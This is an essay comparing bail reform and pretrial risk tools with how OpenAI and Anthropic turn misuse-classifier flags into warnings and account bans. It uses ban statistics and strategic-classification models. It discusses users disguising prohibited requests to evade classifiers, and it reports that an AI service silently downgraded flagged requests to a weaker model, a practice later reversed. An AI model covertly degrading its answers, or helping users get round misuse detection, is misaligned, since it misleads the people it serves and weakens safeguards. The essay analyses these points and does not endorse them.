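# What bail reform and pretrial risk assessment show about account bans for AI misuse

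## What pretrial risk tools and AI misuse classifiers decide

Many American courts use pretrial risk assessment tools, which score arrested people on how likely they are to miss court or be rearrested before trial. A high score can help keep a person in jail. Companies that offer AI systems use misuse classifiers, which score prompts, outputs or whole accounts for signs of prohibited use. Enough flags can lead to an account ban, in which the company withdraws a user's or organisation's access to its service.

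Courts and AI companies can both make the penalty lighter or heavier without changing the classifier. American courts have a long record of how people respond to changes in the penalty, because many jurisdictions cut back money bail in the 2010s and early 2020s and economists measured what defendants did next. AI companies have no comparable public record, so it is unclear whether the results from the courts hold for AI users.

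### From arrest to trial

Suppose police in Kentucky arrest a 24-year-old man for shoplifting. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and missed a court date last year. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) describes what usually happens next in the state. After the man is booked into jail, a pretrial officer collects information about him and the incident. Within 24 hours the officer presents it to a judge, usually by telephone, and the judge sets the terms of release within a few minutes.

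Kentucky is one of four states that have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) statewide. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA from about 750,000 past cases, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, a project that helps courts use the tool. The PSA uses nine facts: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, felony convictions and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

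The tool uses these facts to predict failure to appear (missing a scheduled court date), a new arrest, and a new violent arrest. APPR's *How the PSA Works* shows that each prediction uses a different subset of the facts. The score for failure to appear uses only the pending charge, any earlier conviction, and the recent and older missed dates, so two of its four factors count against the shoplifter. His age is used in the new-arrest score but not in this one. The tool converts the points for failure to appear and new arrest to a scale from 1 to 6, with higher numbers meaning more risk. For a new violent arrest, it reports only whether a warning flag applies.

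All nine facts are settled by the time the officer picks up the telephone, so nothing the man does that night will change his score. Some tools use more information about a person's life. According to a comparison by the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, the commercial tool COMPAS also covers substance use, family, work or education, and living situation, though the specifics are a trade secret.

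The PSA recommends nothing. Local officials write a table that matches scores to suggested conditions of release, and the judge, who also hears about the facts of the case, makes the decision. In Kentucky the judge mostly chooses among three kinds of release:

- Release on recognizance: the man goes home on a promise to return, with no money at risk.
- Unsecured bail: he goes home without paying, and owes a set sum only if he misbehaves.
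- Money bail, also called secured bail: he pays before he leaves, recovers the money if he attends court and avoids new offences, and forfeits it if he does not. Unless he pays, he stays in jail until a judge revisits the amount or the case ends.

In most other states he could use a bail bond company, which posts the bail for a fee, usually a tenth of the amount. He never gets the fee back, however well he behaves, so the fee itself gives him no reason to appear in court. Kentucky banned these companies in 1976.

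Forfeiting bail is only one consequence of pretrial misconduct. If a defendant misses a hearing, the court can issue a warrant, send him a notice, or charge him with contempt and fine him, and a new arrest brings new charges. Albright stresses that people released on recognizance still face these consequences. Ending money bail therefore reduces the penalty for missing a court date but doesn't eliminate it.

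### From a flagged prompt to a ban

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help plan an assault. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag the conversation and trained staff assess it in context. If they find a serious enough violation, the company revokes access, and the user can appeal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Not all of these bans were for misuse, since the grounds listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* also include opening an account from an unsupported location.

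A risk tool predicts what a person may do, whereas a misuse classifier looks for something the user has already done. This affects what each institution can learn from its mistakes. Wheeler's *Setting the threshold for bail decisions* points out that a court that detains a man never finds out whether he would have offended if released. A company can check a classifier's decision by reading the flagged conversation.

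The difference also complicates any comparison between bail and bans. A misuse flag is more like a court's record of missed dates than like a risk score. Under money bail, a high score may lead the judge to demand money, and a missed date forfeits it. Abolishing money bail removes both consequences. Researchers who count missed court dates after such a reform therefore learn mainly how people respond when they no longer forfeit money for missing court or are no longer detained, and much less about how people respond to being scored.

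### The threshold and the stakes

The designer of such a system controls two settings. One is the threshold, the score or number of flags at which the classifier's output triggers a penalty. Wheeler gives the example of a tool that estimates a 30 percent chance that a defendant will commit a crime within three months. That estimate doesn't determine whether the risk is low enough for release, so the same tool can serve a harsh policy or a lenient one.

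The stakes of a classification are how much better off a person is with the favourable outcome than with the unfavourable one. In *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025), the political scientists Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty define the stakes formally as the payoff from a reward minus the payoff from a punishment. Their earlier paper, *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy* (2023), describes eliminating cash bail as a reform that "reduces the stakes" of a high pretrial risk score. It groups this reform with laws that bar landlords from using credit scores, and argues that democratic regulation tends to change the consequences of a classification rather than the algorithm.

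This description of bail reform is simplified. The consequences of a high score depend on the local table and the judge, and some judges demand money without consulting any score. The description still captures what changed for many defendants, but applying it to account bans is an inference, because the 2023 paper's examples of lowered stakes come from bail and credit scoring.

In an invented example, an AI service has 10,000 users, of whom 100 break its rules, a base rate of 1 percent. The service suspends an account for a week after three flags. This catches 90 of the 100 rule-breakers but also 2 percent of the other 9,900 users, or 198 innocent people. Precision, the share of penalised users who broke the rules, is 90 out of 288, or 31 percent. The detection gap, the difference between a rule-breaker's chance of being penalised and an innocent user's, is 90 percent minus 2 percent, or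 88 percentage points.

| Setting | Rule-breakers | Rule-breakers penalised | Innocent users penalised | Precision | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three flags, one-week suspension | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% | 88 points |
| Five flags, one-week suspension | 100 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60 points |
| Three flags, permanent ban | 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% | 88 points |

In the second row, the service changes only the threshold. The figures assume that conduct stays the same and that the stricter test catches 60 percent of rule-breakers and 0.2 percent of other users. Far fewer innocent people lose access, but rule-breakers are more likely to escape detection. In the third row, the service returns to three flags and changes only the stakes. The classifier works as before, but the figures assume that half of the rule-breakers stop when they face a permanent ban. Precision drops to 18 percent because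 there are fewer guilty users and the same number of innocent ones. A penalty can thus reduce misconduct while increasing the share of its remaining targets who are innocent. One would need to know what share of rule-breakers, if any, would actually stop.

Real services also adjust the two settings separately. For customers who build on its models, OpenAI's *Safety checks* lists delayed responses as a milder measure than blocked access.

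### Two ways a penalty can reduce misconduct

Deterrence reduces misconduct because people want to avoid the penalty, while incapacitation makes the misconduct impossible. A man in jail cannot skip his hearing or commit a new offence in town, even if the threat of losing his bail money would not have deterred him.

Money bail can prevent missed court dates both by deterring people and by detaining those who cannot pay, and simple counts of missed dates mix the two effects. Suppose that more people miss court after a reform. Some of them would have paid bail under the old rules and now have less reason to return. Others would have been in jail because they could not pay, and are now free to miss a date. Only the first group shows how people respond to having something to lose. Unsecured bail helps separate the two effects because it threatens a financial loss without detaining anyone for non-payment.

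A banned account likewise sends no more prompts, but the person behind it may open another. This is one form of evasion, which means continuing the prohibited conduct by hiding it from the classifier or returning under another identity. Where evasion is easy, a ban does not incapacitate the user, so its effect on conduct must come mostly from deterrence.

Measuring these effects requires estimating what would have happened without the change. Much of the bail research uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in automatic release on recognizance for people with low risk scores who faced certain non-violent misdemeanour charges. Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county, before and after the programme began. As a made-up example, if missed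 court dates rose from 8 to 14 percent among eligible defendants and from 12 to 14 percent among the rest, the estimated effect would be 6 minus 2, or 4 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Most people released before trial attend their hearings and stay out of trouble, as APPR notes, so even a sizeable relative increase in misconduct may involve few people.

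### What nobody has measured, and where opinion divides

No published study appears to have measured how the severity of a ban changes AI users' behaviour. The closest measurements come from the gaming platform Roblox, where Gleason, Leavitt and Daly randomly varied the length of suspensions and found that longer ones reduced repeat offences (*In Suspense About Suspensions?*, 2025). But Roblox players who break chat rules may have little in common with people who want an AI system's help to commit fraud.

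The evidence on AI misusers themselves concerns penalties other than account bans. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three websites after the US House passed a bill against non-consensual intimate images and a major deepfake site closed. Posting of sexual deepfakes on the three sites did not fall. The two events came within days of each other, so the study cannot separate the effect of the threat of prosecution from the effect of users moving over from the closed site.

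Theory and planning papers fill some of the gap with assumptions. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models writers who face a detector of AI-generated text, with the penalty and the threshold as separate quantities. In the model, a heavy enough penalty can lead some writers to use AI more and edit out the traces. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) treats a ban as extra time that an attacker must spend, and proposes that testers and experts estimate that time.

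Three views of the bail record lead to different expectations about bans. One is that people weigh what they stand to lose, so a lighter penalty leads to more misconduct. Another is that lowering the stakes does little harm, because most people comply whether or not they have money at risk. The third is that the size of a penalty matters less than whether it reliably follows misconduct and whether people can escape it. The disagreement is partly about how much of money bail's effect came from jail itself, and partly about how many people would behave differently if the penalty changed. It also depends on how easily people can evade the penalty, which is where courts and AI companies differ most. A defendant who skips a hearing still has a case, and perhaps a warrant, in his own name, while a banned user may be able to return just by opening a new account.

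## How AI companies turn classifier flags into account bans

How a flag affects a user depends on the steps that follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish outlines of these steps, and Anthropic also publishes totals of bans and appeals. The steps differ between people who use a company's own chatbot and businesses whose software sends requests to its models through a programming interface (API). A business may pass on prompts from thousands of its own users, so the AI company has to decide whom to penalise for a bad prompt.

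### OpenAI's API customers

Suppose a firm runs a homework app on OpenAI's models, and one student keeps asking the app how to grow a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI describes the process in its guide for developers:

1. Classifiers sort requests by level of risk.
2. If the firm's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the firm a warning.
3. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the firm's access to the model.

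At the third step the whole app stops working, including for students who only wanted help with algebra.

OpenAI does not state how high a score must be, or how many high scores count as repeated. The PSA is more open, because a defendant's lawyer can look up which facts raise the score. Secrecy makes it harder for misusers to stay just under the threshold, but it also keeps honest customers from knowing how close they are. The seven days give an honest firm time to find the student, but a firm that is itself the misuser learns that OpenAI has noticed and has about a week to move elsewhere.

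OpenAI can also act against the student alone if the firm attaches a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a stable code for one end user, usually a scrambled email address or user ID, so that OpenAI never learns who the person is. Firms don't have to use identifiers, but OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says that using them makes one user's misuse less likely to disrupt access for everyone else.

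The milder measure against an individual is a delay. Chatbots normally show an answer as the model writes it, but for a user who may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold the answer back while it runs more checks. An innocent student whose request passes loses only a little time, but if the request fails, OpenAI stops it and the student sees no answer.

When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models, and all later requests with that identifier return an error. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". These restrictions currently apply to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, though OpenAI says the criteria may change. Life scientists with a legitimate need can apply to a special access programme.

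How harsh a block that nobody can lift is in practice depends on the firm, because the firm assigns the codes. OpenAI tells its customers that the blocks work only if the customers stop blocked users from opening new accounts. For visitors who have not logged in, both OpenAI and Vercel, which runs a gateway between apps and AI models, suggest using a session ID as the identifier. A block on a session ID presumably lasts no longer than the session, so the student might get back in by starting another.

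When a whole organisation loses access, the loss falls mainly on someone other than the person who misused the model. A student who misuses a homework app loses only the app, but the firm that runs it may lose its business. If the threat deters misuse at all, it must do so mostly through the firm, which has to decide how closely to watch its students. This is roughly like bail, where a relative who puts up the money has a reason to drive the defendant to court.

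### ChatGPT users

According to OpenAI, the automated systems that raise flags in ChatGPT include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Staff who review a flag also read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, send it for closer review or find a violation. OpenAI says it uses people because an automated system may detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent.

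When OpenAI bans a user, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. These users could be arrested as well as banned, so a study of how they respond to bans would have to separate the fear of arrest from the fear of losing an account.

Some violations bring a warning first. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists triggers such as harmful content, attempts to bypass safety filters, and automated spam. A warning leaves the account open, but further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Users can appeal both warnings and bans.

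Other deactivations are unrelated to misuse. OpenAI says it may temporarily suspend an account if it suspects an intruder has taken it over, or deactivate one whose owner fails to complete an identity check. If customers in Italy don't verify their age within 60 days, OpenAI disables their accounts until they do. Users who lose access over verification can regain it by producing a document, which wouldn't help someone banned for planning an assault.

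Some users describe a less orderly process. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI cut off their organisation in March 2026 without warning, never named a violation and rejected an appeal within 24 hours. In *Account Deactivated*, another user quoted a July 2026 reply in which OpenAI upheld a "warning" and refused further appeals, although the user had lost the account.

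Nobody has verified these stories, and users who win their appeals have less reason to post about the experience. OpenAI promises warnings only for certain violations, so banning a user without warning would not break its published process. If the stories are accurate, they still matter for deterrence, because a penalty can discourage a particular kind of conduct only if people know which conduct led to it.

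### Anthropic's warnings, bans and holds

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), some follow special instructions and others have had extra training. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a different kind of harm. Anthropic also uses hash matching to find known images of child sexual abuse.

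When Anthropic believes that a user's prompts break its usage policy, it sends a warning. For API customers, it bases warnings on running thresholds of violations across the whole account. On the homework app's account, ten students who each sent one prohibited prompt could count the same as one student who sent ten. If the threshold is a fixed number of violations, a large app will reach it sooner than a small one with equally well-behaved users. If it is a share of all requests, a large app with a few serious misusers can stay below it because most of its users are harmless. Anthropic does not state which kind it uses.

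Repeated violations of Anthropic's usage policy can lead to a ban. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the policy also lets Anthropic's Safeguards Team slow, limit or suspend access when it suspects a violation.

A banned user can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, after which the Safeguards Team can investigate. Users can dispute a warning by email. Anthropic says replies are currently slower than usual, so a user banned by mistake stays locked out longer.

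Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing then lose access to the organisation's account, but can request a review. Like OpenAI's cut-off, the hold penalises people who did nothing wrong.

Claude subscribers and free users whom Anthropic has banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data, although the type of violation may limit what they can retrieve. They seem to lose somewhat less than the ChatGPT user in the second forum post, who complained of losing conversations and custom tools along with the account.

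### What the ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The table combines its figures from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned, as share of appeals | Overturned, as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
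| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about twenty-five-fold. Appeals rose about as fast as bans, so banned users were no more likely to appeal than before, but their appeals were about three times as likely to succeed. Some appeals probably concern bans from the previous half-year, which makes the percentages approximate, but this could hardly explain such a large increase in the success rate.

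Neither of the last two columns gives the rate at which Anthropic bans innocent people, because more than 96 percent of the bans in early 2026 drew no appeal. If all of those bans were correct, Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes. If mistakes were as common among them as among the appealed bans, it made about 1.2 million. Neither assumption is safe. People who know they broke the rules may not bother to appeal, but an innocent person may also give up and switch to another chatbot. Reviewers can also make mistakes, by restoring a guilty user's account or rejecting an innocent user's appeal. To get a better estimate, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of bans, including those without an appeal.

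Even a perfect count of mistaken bans would not give the precision of the misuse classifiers, because not all the bans were for misuse. Anthropic's count also includes bans for unsupported locations and for breaking its consumer and commercial terms. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), users complained that Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Such a ban can be correct under the regional rules even if the user did not misuse Claude. The complaints date from October 2026, after the last period in the table, but the regional rules already applied.

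Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports about child sexual abuse to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. Even if every report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up about 0.1 percent of the total. The company's case studies do not show what a typical ban is for either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations such as cyberattacks, surveillance and scams, which the company describes as its most notable and novel cases.

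### Why bans rose in 2026

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump alongside its figures. A broader definition of a ban does not seem to explain it, because the jump lies between the last two rows, which use the same description. In the editions covering 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic mentions only violations of the usage policy, whereas in the edition for late 2025 it adds the terms of service and the regional rules. If it began counting more kinds of ban at that point, comparisons with the first two rows are unreliable.

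Growth probably accounts for part of the increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which is also roughly an eightfold rise. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts, because free users bring in nothing and a single large business can bring in a lot.

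Stricter age checks may also have contributed. *Anthropic Enforces Age Policy, Locking Out Under-18 Users* describes how the company began to look for signs in conversations that a user was a minor. If many of the new bans rested on guesses about age, adults could have overturned them by proving their age, which would fit the higher success rate of appeals. Anthropic has not confirmed this. Growth alone would not explain the higher rate, since a larger service using the same methods should make mistakes in about the same proportion.

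Anthropic told investors in a filing that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It received this money before it limited or ended their access. Anthropic also said it had expanded its systems for detecting violations and restricting accounts in August and September, too late to affect most of that revenue. Revenue from these customers gives the company a financial reason to be slow with penalties, although it says it expects their share to shrink.

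We also can't tell from the figures whether bans deter anyone. The number of bans depends on how many people break the rules and how many of them the company catches. Bans fell by more than a third between late 2024 and early 2025, which could mean that users behaved better or that Anthropic detected less. The totals count accounts rather than people, so someone who opens ten accounts and loses them all adds ten bans. The total can therefore be high even if bans deter no one. Anthropic doesn't report how many banned users return.

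Courts can measure deterrence more easily than AI companies can, because a court knows when a defendant misses a hearing, whatever penalty follows, while a company knows only about the misuse it detects. To measure it, a company would have to keep its classifiers and thresholds fixed while it changed the penalty, or check a random sample of conversations by some independent method.

### Penalties lighter than a ban

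AI companies can choose from a wide range of penalties, and the lightest barely affect the user. When a model refuses a request, the user can immediately rephrase it. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause in which Anthropic reserves the right to "block or modify model outputs" when a prompt breaks its policy. These measures can prevent a particular harm but give the user little reason to stop trying.

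Ending the chat is a little more severe. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation. Roth's *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations* describes this as a last resort for users who keep asking for harmful content after several refusals. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect the model's possible welfare rather than to punish the user, and the penalty is slight. *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025) explains that the user can start a new chat straight away, or edit an earlier message and try again.

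Anthropic has since made some of this conduct a violation. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added a rule against abusing its models, which took effect on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme and repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, not ordinary frustration. Users who once risked only having a chat ended may now risk losing their accounts, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) notes that Claude can still simply end extreme conversations.

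A company can also answer a flagged request with a weaker model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026 as its most capable model for general use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the service downgraded some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document, but a researcher who used Fable 5 to help build another AI system could still receive a weaker model's answer and mistake it for Fable 5's best.

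AI researchers objected to the secrecy, and some objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI self-improvement, it should stop using its own best model for frontier work and give everyone else access.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy within a day or so of the release. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for any refused request. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez. The company kept the restriction, noting that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude. It said that it did not want foreign adversaries to use the model to catch up with the United States, for example by optimising their chips, and that the vast majority of coding and machine-learning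 work would not be affected.

The disputed penalty was a secret downgrade, which cannot deter a user who never notices it. It works more like incapacitation, since it withholds the stronger model's help with that request. A visible downgrade gives people a reason to avoid prohibited requests, and lets honest users complain or treat the weaker answer with caution. It also helps anyone trying to get round the classifier, because each fallback shows them that a prompt has triggered it. Anthropic could learn something about this trade-off by comparing flagged requests before and after the change, but the comparison would be weak, with only a day or two of secret downgrades to draw on.

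## The view that behaviour follows the stakes

If people weigh what they stand to lose before they act, heavier penalties should reduce misconduct. In the formal version of this view, though, a penalty gives people a reason to follow a rule only if following it makes the penalty less likely.

### Changing conduct or changing appearances

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. In his account, people deciding whether to offend weigh the gain against the punishment, discounted by the chance of escaping it. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) extends the idea to algorithms. In its model, people gain money from crime but are penalised if an adjudicator declares them guilty, so the adjudicator's rule for deciding guilt determines how many of them offend.

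Computer scientists started from a different worry, that people would change their data without changing their behaviour. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that considers the number of books in an applicant's home because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The paper treats this as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other alters the data, at some cost, to get a better result. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the stakes are 2, and a rejected applicant will alter the data to get in if doing so costs less than that. If the stakes were higher, parents would buy more books that nobody reads, and this would not make their children better pupils.

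Altering the data can defeat a person's own purpose, which limits how far this can go. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who wants to spread malware can change many things about a message, but the message is useless without the link. Similarly, someone who wants a chatbot's help with fraud can probably disguise the request only until the answer stops being useful.

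### The compliance formula

In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty let people change their actual conduct. The designer announces a rule, and each person decides whether to comply. The algorithm sees only a noisy score of that decision, and hands out a reward or a punishment. The model uses these quantities:

- c is what it costs a person to comply. It varies between people, and the designer can't see it. For someone who would rather comply anyway, it is negative.
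- r₁ is the payoff from the reward, r₀ is the payoff from the punishment, and r = r₁ − r₀ is the stakes.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the chance that a person who complies gets the reward.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the chance that a person who breaks the rule gets the reward anyway.
- F describes how costs are spread across the population: F(x) is the share of people whose cost is x or less.

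"Positive" here means the favourable outcome, so a false positive is a rule-breaker who goes unpunished. But for misuse filters, the term usually means an innocent user who gets flagged.

A person who complies can expect r₁ × TPR + r₀ × (1 − TPR) − c. A person who breaks the rule can expect r₁ × FPR + r₀ × (1 − FPR). Subtracting the second from the first leaves r × (TPR − FPR) − c, so a person complies if

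c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

The term in brackets is the detection gap. A rule-breaker's chance of punishment is 1 − FPR and a complier's is 1 − TPR, so the difference is also TPR − FPR. The share of people who comply is therefore F(r × gap).

The stakes and the gap affect compliance only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. If the gap is zero, even a severe penalty changes nothing, and only people who would have complied anyway do so. In Penn and Patty's 2023 paper, voters choose the stakes. Every classifier that makes any use of the evidence then leads to the same level of compliance, because voters can make up for a small gap with larger stakes.

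In the 2025 paper's numerical example, the cost of complying is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so 16 percent of people have a cost below zero and comply without any incentive. Scores average 1 for people who comply and 0 for people who don't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The designer rewards every score above −0.26. About 90 percent of compliers and 60 percent of rule-breakers score above this threshold, a gap of 0.29. The stakes are 4, so people comply if their cost is below 4 × 0.29, or about 1.17, which is true of 91 percent of the population.

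The table applies the formula to other stakes, keeping the threshold at −0.26. Only the 16 and 91 percent figures come from the paper.

| Stakes (r) | r × gap | Share who comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 57% |
| 4 | 1.17 | 91% |
| 8 | 2.35 | almost 100% |

Doubling the stakes from 2 to 4 adds 34 percentage points, but doubling them again to 8 adds only 9, because by then most people who might respond have already done so.

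For the theory to hold, people near the cutoff only have to notice that breaking the rule has become a slightly worse bet. Nobody needs to calculate exact odds, and everyone else can carry on as before. As long as the gap is positive and people can only comply or not, raising the stakes cannot reduce compliance in any population, even if the distribution isn't normal.

The theory can be right even if most people behave the same after a penalty changes, because the formula predicts this wherever few people are near the cutoff. This also makes the theory hard to test. If a reform has little effect, people may be ignoring the stakes, the gap may have been small, or hardly anyone may have been near the cutoff. To tell which, a researcher would need to know the gap and something about the costs.

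### Accuracy and deterrence are different aims

If the designer rewards high scores, the most accurate threshold in the example is −0.26, which classifies 85 percent of people correctly. Penn and Patty found that rewarding only scores *below* −1.55 raises accuracy to 87 percent, but compliance falls to 7 percent.

Under this rule, people who comply are slightly less likely to get the reward than people who don't, so even some people who would have complied without any incentive stop. Compliance falls to 7 percent. Classifying people is hardest when half of them comply, but at 7 percent the designer can be right most of the time by punishing almost everyone.

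A designer who cares only about compliance would choose the threshold with the widest gap. With the figures in the example, that is 0.5.

| Rule | Gap | Accuracy | Share who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scores below −1.55 | −0.06 | 87% | 7% |
| Reward scores above −0.26 | 0.29 | 85% | 91% |
| Reward scores above 0.5 | 0.38 | 69% | 98% |

The last rule, which is not in the paper, gets nearly everyone to comply but punishes 31 percent of those who do. AI companies are unlikely to reward suspicious-looking accounts on purpose, but a company that picks its classifier by accuracy on a fixed set of old conversations can't see how the classifier will affect what users do next. A more accurate classifier could deter less.

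Some aims avoid the perverse result. Penn and Patty prove that a designer who gives the favourable outcome only to people sufficiently likely to have complied will never choose a rule that discourages compliance. A company that limits the number of misusers among the accounts it leaves open would have such an aim.

### When people can cheat

Penn and Patty add a third option they call cheating, where a person makes their score look better without following the rule. If complying costs a person c, cheating costs them κ × c, where κ (kappa) is between 0 and 1. Cheating is a form of evasion, and the designer counts it as breaking the rule.

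An invented example shows how this changes the effect of a penalty. The chance of the favourable outcome is 0.95 for people who comply, 0.85 for people who cheat, and 0.40 for people who break the rule openly. The costs of complying are the same as before, and cheating costs 40 percent as much, so κ is 0.4.

Each person compares neighbouring options:

1. Complying instead of cheating raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.10 and costs an extra 0.6 × c. It is worthwhile if c is at most r × 0.10 / 0.6, or 0.17 × r.
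2. Cheating instead of breaking the rule openly raises the chance by 0.45 and costs 0.4 × c. It is worthwhile if c is at most r × 0.45 / 0.4, or 1.125 × r.

With stakes of 1, people comply if their cost is below 0.17, cheat if it is between 0.17 and 1.125, and break the rule openly if it is higher. The last column of the table is the total who get the unfavourable outcome, including the 5 percent of compliers the classifier gets wrong.

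| Stakes (r) | Comply | Cheat | Break the rule openly | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% | 45% | 33% |
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 11% | 17% |
| 2 | 37% | 63% | almost 0% | 11% |
| 4 | 63% | 37% | almost 0% | 9% |
| 8 | 95% | 5% | almost 0% | 5% |

When the stakes rise from 0.5 to 1, open violation falls from 45 to 11 percent, but compliance rises only from 20 to 25 percent. Most of the people who respond to the heavier penalty start hiding their violations. If cheating were impossible, the same increase would raise compliance from 33 to 54 percent.

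The two differences in odds explain this. Each extra unit of stakes adds 0.45 to the advantage of cheating over open violation, but only 0.10 to the advantage of complying over cheating. A heavier penalty therefore gives people a much stronger reason to hide their violations than to comply.

A company that tracked only its bans would overestimate how much rule-breaking falls with this change. The share of people who receive a penalty falls by about half, from 33 to 17 percent, but the share who break the rule falls only from 80 to 75 percent.

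Much heavier penalties do work in this example. At stakes of 4, most people comply because the 15 percent chance of being punished for cheating is now enough to deter them. Real penalties may not be able to go that high, though. An AI company can take away no more than the account is worth to its owner, and perhaps much less if the owner can replace it.

Whether anyone cheats at all also doesn't depend on the stakes. Penn and Patty show that nobody cheats if κ is at least the advantage of cheating over open violation divided by the advantage of complying over open violation. Here that ratio is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82, and it does not include r. Better detection of disguised misuse can eliminate cheating, which a heavier penalty cannot do. If the classifier cut a cheater's chance of a good outcome from 0.85 to 0.60, nobody would cheat, and at stakes of 1 compliance would rise from 25 to 54 percent.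 Open violation would also rise, from 11 to 46 percent, because some former cheaters would no longer find it worthwhile to hide their misuse.

Penn and Patty also consider a designer who discourages cheating by being lenient to people with low scores. In one example, the designer rewards low and high scores and punishes only a band in the middle, where many cheaters end up. Compared with the best single threshold, this rule cuts cheating from 35 to 21 percent of the population and lowers compliance only from 65 to 63 percent. An AI company could hardly use this rule for dangerous requests, because it would have to let some obvious violations pass.

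The model assumes that people who find it hard to comply also find it hard to cheat. This may not suit AI services, where rewording a prompt may take everyone about the same effort. If the effort is the same for everyone, rule-breakers switch from acting openly to hiding more abruptly as the stakes rise. In the invented example, if the effort of cheating is set at 0.3 for everyone, all rule-breakers act openly at stakes of 0.5 and all of them hide at stakes of 1. Compliance rises from 33 to 42 percent.

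In the model of AI-text detectors by Jagadeesan and colleagues, a heavy penalty can lead some writers to use more AI even without this assumption. The features that reveal AI use can also make the writing worse, so editing them out to avoid detection removes a drawback of using AI. The paper proves that such writers can exist but does not estimate how many there are.

### Whether people know the rule

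The formula assumes that people know the stakes and the gap. Users of AI services know neither precisely, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep their thresholds secret. They can respond only to the gap they think exists. In the first example, if everyone thought the gap was half its true size, stakes of 4 would have the same effect as stakes of 2, and compliance would be 57 percent instead of 91. A company could then improve compliance by convincing users that it catches misuse as often as it does, without changing its classifier or its penalty.

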